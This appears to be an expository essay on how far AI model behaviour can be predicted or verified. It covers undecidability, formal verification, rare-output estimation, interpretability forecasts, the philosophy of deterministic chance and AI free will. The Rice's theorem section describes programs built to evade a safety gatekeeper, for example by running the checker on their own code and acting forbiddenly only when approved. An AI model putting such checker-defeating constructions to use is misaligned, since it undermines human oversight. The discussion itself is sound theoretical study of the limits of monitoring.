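
### Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that such questions cannot be answered in general. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. The theorem shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

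The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a threat. One could then test whether any other program stops by writing a new program that runs it silently and prints a threat when it finishes. The checker would predict a threat only if the original program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

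*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this proof to AI by treating a model as equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) claims that every nontrivial property of an agent's interactive behaviour is undecidable. These results are about whole classes of programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not rule out a correct answer about a particular function. The theorem also doesn't apply to runs of a limited number of steps. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which anyone can settle by running it for seven steps.

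*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theorem from ordinary code to machines built from neural networks that process a sequence step by step. The theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a bounded context, because the model can receive only finitely many inputs. If the server always does its arithmetic in the same way, each input has one output distribution, so the model's behaviour is a finite table and a procedure could in principle check every row. Nobody could carry out that check, because the table has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows for prompts of one length alone.

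Agents can escape this limit by writing programs that run outside the model. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. By watching programs run, the gatekeeper can eventually catch every one that does something forbidden, but no method can certify every program that never will.

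Every such question becomes decidable when programs have a time limit, but checking can still be slow. Suppose programs may run for a million steps, and a checker always reaches a verdict within 100,000. A program could run the checker on its own code, then do the forbidden thing if the checker approves it and nothing if the checker rejects it. The verdict would be wrong either way. Pérez-Acle uses a similar argument to prove that an always-correct checker must use nearly the whole time limit on at least one program.

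That program exists only to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction was not typical. The theorems therefore rule out a perfect checker for all programs, but do not show how hard it is to establish something about one trained model.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a system has a property for every allowed input. A very small network shows how this works and why it becomes difficult. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network with two ReLU units computes

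$$y = \max(x, 0) - \max(x-1, 0)$$

for inputs $x$ between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because it ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$. Splitting the problem gives the exact answer. If $x$ is at most 1, the second term is zero and $y = x$. If $x$ is larger, $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. So $y$ always lies between 0 and 1.

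Each additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases to check, so 300 units could give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of networks this size, which were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, without checking most of the cases separately. They proved, for example, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The networks had only five inputs, such as distance and speed, so engineers could state exactly which situations the proof covered. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so almost certainly no method is fast on every network.

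Later tools can handle much larger image classifiers, but they mostly check a narrower property, whether any tiny change to one given picture would change its label. No comparable proof appears to exist for how a frontier language model behaves across all prompts. One obstacle is size, and another is that a proof needs an exact mathematical definition of the property, which nobody has for a harmful reply. A proof could use a substitute, such as whether the reply contains a certain string, but it would then cover only the substitute.

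### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many systems, including some with very simple rules, are computationally irreducible, meaning that no way of finding out what they will do is much faster than following them step by step. If language models are like this, no way of predicting their output is much faster than running them.

Nobody has proved that every method of answering some question about a trained language model needs roughly as much computation as the model itself. Such a proof would have to specify the question and cover many prompts, since a program can handle any single prompt by simply printing the right answer. Proofs of this kind are very rare for specific functions, and Pérez-Acle's result is not one, because it concerns checkers that must handle every program.

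The failure to find a shortcut is some evidence for irreducibility, but its strength depends on how hard people have looked and what they wanted to predict. Zhou and colleagues built assessors that used 19 ratings of a question to predict a model's success much better than chance, without running the model. The assessors made too many errors to refute a strict claim of irreducibility, but they show that predicting something useful about a model's output can take much less computation than running the model. Irreducibility is more plausible for the exact wording of a long reply.

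### Rare outputs and internal activity

For many purposes it is enough to know how often something happens over a stated range of inputs. Some events are too rare to measure by ordinary sampling, so researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, have tried to estimate their frequency from what happens inside the model.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model outputs a given rare token. The models were three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers, and they always output the highest-scoring token. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as fragments of computer code. Wu and Hilton chose tokens that the models output between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion,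 and found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

Some of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal activity during ordinary runs, just before the model computes its scores. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial records. The method estimates the token's probability as the share of these records that would produce it.

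Suppose the token ranks first only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 runs. The 65,536 runs will contain about 6.6 extreme cases of each part, which may never occur together. Pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 have both parts extreme, for an estimate of one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still tend to be extreme at the same time, or never be extreme at the same time.

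Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no triggering inputs for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while the recombination method usually gave estimates that were too high. A new method, which moves towards the rare event in stages by changing the model's internal activity, gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates counted much more.

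### Estimates without running the network

All these methods still run the model on samples. ARC has since tried to calculate averages directly from the weights, which it calls mechanistic estimation. A single ReLU unit shows why this can be more efficient. If its input $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z, 0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

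or about 0.399 when $\sigma$ is 1. Sampling would need about 21,000 draws to bring the standard error down to 1% of this value.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, 2026) extended this to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks whose layers alternate between weighted sums and a function such as ReLU. The method starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. It tracks the averages, how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of these improves the estimate in sufficiently wide networks but takes more computation. With 256 units per layer there are 65,536 pairs and about 4.3 billion groups of four, although the researchers found ways to avoid storing every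 combination.

The tests used networks with random, untrained weights and compared the method's error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. At a width of 256, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest level of detail. A network with four hidden layers of this width has about 330,000 weights, so a model with 8 billion weights is roughly 24,000 times as large.

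The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. That many samples would almost always have included no cases of the event. Wu and colleagues hope developers can eventually train models against such estimates, so that the models learn to avoid dangerous events that never came up in training. In a small trial, they used this approach to train a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

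The biggest difference between these networks and a language model is that a language model's weights are not random. The approximations work because the many small influences on a unit in a wide random network mostly act independently, but training creates structure that can make them act together. The method also needs a formula for the inputs, and there is none for what people type into a chatbot. According to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team moved from small transformers to random networks. This made the problem less realistic but let them prove results about their algorithms.

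The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more ambitious longer-term goal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. Wu and colleagues also conjecture a version for trained networks, which they acknowledge is bold. If it holds, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

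The trained version assumes that the estimator has the training history. This history adds nothing to what the weights and the input determine, but it could make the calculation much easier, just as knowing how someone made a code can help to break it. An outsider who has only the published weights might then have enough information but no efficient way to use it. The evidence so far covers only wide, fairly shallow random networks, and the problem is not fully solved even for these. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on them.

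### Predictions from interpretability

Interpretability researchers look for understandable structure in a network's internal activity. If they find a short account of how a model works, it might predict behaviour on untested inputs. Persona vectors do this for general tendencies, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs a significant challenge for current methods.

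*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether findings about a model's internals can predict when Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had located where the model represents the results of the two comparisons. For a new question, the researchers copy the activity at that location into runs on other questions that the model answers correctly. If the copied activity reliably leads to the answer the model gave to the new question, they predict that this answer is right.

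The table compares this method, called counterfactual simulation, with the model's confidence in the first tokens of its answer. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each row shows a change that made the model less accurate.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, names from another language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
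| Price limits, different currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The method did best where researchers understood the mechanism well. MMLU covers many subjects that share little except the multiple-choice format, so researchers knew only a small part of how the model answers its questions. The method's advantage over confidence was small there.

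Counterfactual simulation is useful when nobody knows the right answer. But it takes more computation than running the model once to see what it does, because it needs the model's own answer first and then many further runs.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to a real forecast, though with very small models. They trained 270 transformers, each with at most about 150,000 weights, to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test strings. The rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested, and the models differed in how they classified these strings. As in the medical example, nobody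 could tell from the ordinary results which rule a model would follow.

A model's internal activity on ordinary strings often predicted how it would treat new ones. Attention is divided among several parts called heads, and in some models one head picked out the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. Among 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But 32% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head. In a second task, 79 models turned English statements into questions. A similar internal sign was right 76% of the time and missed 15% of the models that followed the predicted rule.

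The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, models with one type of bracket-tracking head followed the nesting rule less, as expected. Models with the other, more common type followed it more, so those heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule. Li and colleagues argue that a sign can help predict a behaviour even if it isn't part of the mechanism. Their results support this, but a sign that is only correlated with a behaviour may stop predicting it in models trained differently.

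The forecast also left much of the behaviour unexplained. Many models followed neither rule perfectly, and 18 of those with a single layer judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. This habit did not affect their ordinary test scores. To learn which internal signs were informative, the researchers needed a large population of similar models whose behaviour on the new strings they could check. A company with one new frontier model has no such population, and it may not know which unfamiliar inputs to make predictions for.

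## Whether chance at the level of behaviour is real

Suppose a model sampled at temperature 1 refuses a certain request 30% of the time. The full details of each case fix the reply, so the 30% may seem to measure only what the forecaster doesn't know. Many philosophers, including Karl Popper and David Lewis, have held that a deterministic world leaves no room for objective chance, meaning probability that belongs to the world rather than to anyone's state of knowledge. Others think a system can be deterministic in detail but chancy at a coarser level of description, which treats many detailed states as one. If they are right, the 30% could be as objective a fact about the model as the number of its weights.

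### Detailed states and coarse states

*Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) sets out the argument formally. A system has a set of possible states, and a history $h$ gives its state $h(t)$ at each time $t$. The laws allow only some histories. A history is deterministic if, at every time, the laws allow only one continuation of its past.

A coarser description puts detailed states into groups. If the function $\sigma$ gives the group of each detailed state, every detailed history produces a coarse history

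$$\bar{h}(t) = \sigma(h(t))$$

The same definition of determinism applies to coarse histories. Two detailed histories can produce the same coarse history up to some point and different ones afterwards. The complete coarse history up to that point then has more than one possible continuation, so the coarse level is indeterministic even though the detailed level is deterministic.

Butterfield (2011), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, asks whether a system's present coarse state, which groups together many detailed states, fixes its next coarse state. He says that two levels mesh if the detailed rule sends all the states in a group to the same group. Large-scale laws can work because levels mesh, at least approximately. For example, the particles in a drop of dye follow tangled paths through still water, but the concentration of the dye spreads according to a simple equation.

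Butterfield does not find it mysterious when levels fail to mesh. For example, in the pilot-wave theory of quantum mechanics, particles have exact positions and the detailed rule is deterministic, but someone who describes the system only by its quantum state sees random results with the usual quantum probabilities.

### A cycle of four states

Suppose a system cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, and an observer writes A when the state is 1 or 2 and B when it is 3 or 4. After a single A, the next letter could be A (if the state was 1) or B (if it was 2), so the levels do not mesh. But any two consecutive letters determine all later ones.

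| Last two letters | Present state | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | B |
| A, B | 3 | B |
| B, B | 4 | A |
| B, A | 1 | A |

An observer who remembered only the latest letter would always have to forecast 50% for each letter. This forecast would be right half the time, but only because the observer had forgotten useful information.

Butterfield also considers restoring determinism by redrawing the groups. In the cycle, merging groups until they mesh puts all four states into one group, which makes the record perfectly predictable but useless. Splitting each group according to where its members go next returns us to the four original states.

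### The doubling map

In other systems, no amount of splitting is enough. The doubling map, for example, starts with a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. At each step it doubles the number and keeps only the fractional part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, then 0.2 (the fractional part of 1.2), 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 again. The exact starting value determines every later value.

An observer writes L when the number is below one half and R otherwise. The record from 0.3 begins L, R, L, L, R, R, L. The record from 0.31 has the same first six letters, but the seventh is R.

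The letters are the binary digits of the starting value, with L for 0 and R for 1, so each letter halves the range in which that value can lie. After L, R, for example, the value must be at least 0.25 and less than 0.5. The next letter is L if the value is below 0.375 and R otherwise. However long the record becomes, half of the remaining range leads to L and half to R, so every sequence of letters is possible and the earlier letters never determine the next one.

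Recording which quarter or eighth the number lies in would not determine the next entry either. List and Pivato make these points with the tent map, which is closely related to the doubling map, and report that chance remains when they divide its range into any finite number of parts.

The set of possible histories does not determine how likely each one is. List and Pivato suggest giving all sequences of the same length equal probability, because each corresponds to an equally wide range of starting values. The letters then behave like tosses of a fair coin. List and Pivato accept that other probabilities would also fit the set of possible histories, so the argument that chance can exist at the coarse level is stronger than the argument for any particular probabilities. This is less of a problem for a language model, because softmax supplies the probabilities.

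### Which example do language models resemble?

A short record of a model's replies can remove some uncertainty about its behaviour. A user who sends a new prompt at temperature zero to a server with batch-invariant kernels may have no idea what the reply will be. After the first reply, however, the user can predict every later reply to that prompt, because it will be the same as long as the configuration doesn't change. Similarly, if a company permanently assigns each user to one of two versions of a model, a few replies may be enough to show which version a user has.

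Sampling at a temperature above zero is more like the doubling map, provided that the server uses a fresh seed for each reply. The random number generator's detailed state changes by a fixed rule, but the text shows only which token's segment each number fell into. Earlier replies do not determine the next one, however many there are.

The resemblance is not exact. If a system has $N$ detailed states and receives nothing from outside, a record of at most $N$ steps determines everything after it. The doubling map is exempt from this limit only because its starting value can have infinitely many digits. A pseudorandom generator has finitely many states, so in principle a long enough record determines the rest, as in the cycle.

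A fresh seed prevents this because it adds new input, such as the time on a clock. Other people's requests also keep adding new input, so the rounding noise that Karelin and colleagues called intrinsic is open to influences outside a single user's record.

### Why List and Pivato call it chance

List and Pivato start from six requirements for objective chance, adapted from a 2007 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer:

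- Someone who learns the chance of an event should believe in the event to exactly that degree, whatever else they know about the past.
- Only possible events can have a chance above zero.
- Only future events can have a chance strictly between 0 and 1.
- If two situations are exactly alike in themselves, the chances in them are the same.
- Chances come from the laws of the system, not from an observer's attitudes.
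- Causes normally raise the chances of their effects.

In a deterministic system, the past leaves only one possible future, so a chance of 30% would violate the first three requirements. Schaffer concluded that determinism excludes such chances. List and Pivato agree that it does within any single level, but they apply the requirements to each level separately. In the L and R record of the doubling map, every past has more than one continuation, so chances of 50% can meet all six requirements. In *Deterministic Chance*, Glynn (2010) had already defended chances that depend on the level, but List and Pivato thought that earlier versions of this view had not ruled out that such chances merely reflect ignorance.

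By their test, a probability expresses only ignorance if it becomes 0 or 1 once the complete history at the same level, up to the present, is added. Suppose a gambler is about to throw two dice. The chance of two ones is 1/36, and no record of earlier throws would change that. If the gambler has already thrown the dice behind a screen, an onlooker should still say 1/36, but the result is now part of the history and the onlooker hasn't seen it. The physics of the tumbling dice may be deterministic in both cases.

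An evaluator may forecast 30% refusals both in 1,000 stored, unread replies to a prompt and in another 1,000 that the model has yet to generate. By this test, the forecast for any one stored reply expresses ignorance, since reading the reply would settle whether it is a refusal, while the forecast for a future reply expresses chance.

List and Pivato argue that someone who attributes every probability in a deterministic system to ignorance cannot make this distinction. That seems too strong, because such a person can distinguish ignorance of what the record contains from ignorance of details the record omits, and can agree that reading the stored replies would remove only the first kind.

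A better argument is that nobody can be sure they have reached the lowest level. List and Pivato prove that any indeterministic system could arise from a more detailed deterministic one. For example, each detailed state could consist of a clock and a book containing the whole history of the world, past and future. The book never changes and the clock advances predictably, so the detailed system is deterministic. An observer who sees only the entry for the current time sees the original indeterministic history. They also prove the reverse, that any deterministic system could arise from a more detailed indeterministic one. So if real chance required indeterminism at the lowest level, no observation could establish that a coin toss involved chance.

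This argument is weaker for a language model. Engineers know which finer level matters, because they wrote the sampler and can record its seed.

### Can someone who knows the seed call it chance?

Schaffer answers that probabilities of this kind are well informed but still epistemic. Someone who had the complete case could run the model privately and then win every bet against a person who relied on the 30%. If the 30% were a real chance, both people would have to be 30% confident of a refusal to meet the first requirement on the list.

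List and Pivato reply that the objection rests on a category mistake. The seed does not exist at the coarse level, so it cannot bear on the chance of a coarse event. Anyone who uses the seed has moved to another level, where the chances are different.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how one relates coarse events to detailed ones. In the doubling map, "the third letter is R" can stand for the set of starting values that produce an R in third place. Given the exact starting value, the probability of that set is well defined and always 0 or 1. List and Pivato themselves note that their coarse events have the same structure as a selection of the detailed ones. Keeping the levels apart is therefore a choice rather than a mathematical requirement.

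There are also good reasons to combine levels. Suppose a customer compares the records of two models.

| Model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 810 of 900 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
| Y | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |

Model X looks much better overall, but Y did better on both easy and hard tasks and only looks worse because it received more hard ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The customer should choose Y whether a task is easy or hard, and can see this only by using the finer description to correct the coarser one. List and Pivato could describe this as moving to a finer level, which they allow, but their theory doesn't explain why the customer ought to move, because they deliberately make no claim about which level is right.

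### Is the outcome already settled?

Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, thinks that the debate has reached a stalemate over the word "possible". Both sides agree that an event with some chance of happening must be possible, but one side means possible given every detail and the other means possible given a coarse description. He therefore offers an argument that avoids the word:

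1. If it is a matter of chance whether something will happen, it is not yet settled whether it will happen.
2. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle everything about the future.
3. So in a deterministic world, nothing is a matter of chance.

Appealing to levels is a less convincing reply to this argument. Eagle points out that if something is settled, it seems to be settled however anyone describes it. A coarse description can leave this fact out without changing it.

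Eagle thinks that most defenders of deterministic chance should reject the second premise. On one view, the laws of nature are only the best summary of everything that ever happens, including the future. If the future could still turn out differently, the laws could too, so they are not yet settled and cannot settle anything else. He admits, though, that the second premise is so plausible that a neutral reader may prefer to conclude that deterministic chance is impossible.

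The reply is also weak for a model whose seed is already on disk. Most people would say the model's output is settled once the weights, the prompt and the rest of the configuration are also fixed, whatever they think about laws of nature. They might hesitate if the server will take its seed from the clock when the user presses a key, because nothing on the server yet determines when that will happen.

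Other philosophers think the burden of proof lies with those who deny deterministic chance. Emery argues in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation* that denying it brings in substantial metaphysical commitments that our best science does not require.

*What is Stochastic Supervenience?* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a criterion for telling real chance from ignorance. In its framework, a detailed state $b$ fixes a probability distribution $\Phi(b)$ over coarse outcomes instead of a single outcome. The remaining probability counts as real chance if it remains under every finer division of the detailed states that the relevant laws recognise.

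If $b$ is a model's weights and prompt, $\Phi(b)$ is its output distribution. Calculating this distribution does not involve seeds, so if the laws used in that calculation are the only relevant ones, the 30% counts as real chance. If the relevant laws also include the rules of the random number generator, each seed gives only one reply (rounding aside), and the 30% counts as ignorance. The criterion is useful because people must say which laws they have in mind to apply it, but both sides of the dispute still get the answer they started with.

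### List on free will in AI systems

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) applies the same framework to AI. List thinks that free will requires alternative possibilities at the level where we describe a system as an agent with beliefs, goals and options. A description at that level can leave several actions open even if the system runs a deterministic program that leaves only one. He therefore does not ask whether a system's algorithms are indeterministic.

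List also rejects unpredictability as a test of free will. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he argues that he is still making a choice. If he is right, changing a model's temperature, even to zero, would neither give it free will nor take it away.

Instead he asks whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as meeting three conditions:

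- It is an intentional agent, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- It has causal control over its actions. Without the relevant intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have acted again.

A thermostat fails because a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well, and List says the same of a chess computer. He thinks a more complex AI system could pass if explanations that leave out its beliefs and goals were practically infeasible. He discusses the objection that language models give inconsistent answers to different prompts and so may have no stable beliefs, and he cites work that treats this as largely an empirical question. (Parts of it may have no definite answer, if the indeterminacy that Quine and Davidson found in interpretation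 extends to models.)

One difficulty is that practical infeasibility depends on the available tools. If interpretability researchers found a simple mechanical account of a model, the model would seem to lose its free will without having changed. List can partly answer this by treating a good explanation as evidence that a capacity exists, rather than as what makes it exist. The researchers would then have discovered that the model never had free will.

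### What List's critics say

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, criticises List's earlier account of human free will. Wright accepts that a coarse level of description can be indeterministic when the detailed level is not. But he points out that theories of choice aim to explain behaviour, not to establish when people deserve blame. The alternatives these theories assume may be enough to explain behaviour but not enough for moral responsibility, the subject of the traditional free will debate. He also uses a thought experiment, the "atomic slit case", to argue that microscopic facts are relevant to what an agent can do.

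*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar criticism of the argument about AI, claiming that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without human intervention. It says that real free will also requires a system to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, and that this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt. It warns that if people call current systems free, developers will be able to say that the system made the decision and they did not.

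List's paper already answers part of this. In his view, free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. A developer therefore could not escape blame just by showing that a system meets the three conditions. List's third condition also requires high-level states to cause things, and Butterfield cites him among the defenders of such causes, which contradicts the critics' claim that he leaves no room for them. The worry that companies would misuse the word "free" is more serious, because their press releases may leave out the paper's careful definition.

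### What changes for an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator samples a model's replies to one prompt 1,000 times with fresh seeds and sees 300 refusals. The 30% rate is the best forecast for the next run, whether or not it is a real chance. The error bars and the number of runs needed for a given precision are also the same either way, because the calculations assume only that the runs are independent and have the same refusal rate. Both sides of the debate agree that someone with the complete case, including the seed, could make a better forecast by running it.

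The choice of view affects what an evaluator can claim. An evaluator who accepts List and Pivato's argument can say that the model has a 30% chance of refusing, but has to name the level, such as these weights, this exact prompt and this temperature, because the chance could be quite different for a request described only by its topic. An evaluator who sides with Schaffer would call the same 30% a well-informed forecast, and would need to give the same details for anyone else to use it.

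Calling variation "chance" can also discourage people from looking for its cause. List and Pivato's test helps prevent this because the evaluator has to check the existing record first. If refusals come in long runs, perhaps because the service keeps switching between two versions of the model, recent replies will predict the next one better than a constant 30% forecast does. At least part of the variation is then like the cycle, and the evaluator can improve the forecast without knowing the seed.

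If the record does not help, a more detailed description still might. To replay one harmful reply, an engineer needs the seed and the rest of the complete case, even if the reply was a matter of chance at the level of the conversation. Making such replies rarer means changing the output distribution, for example by further training, and this holds even if every past reply was fully determined.
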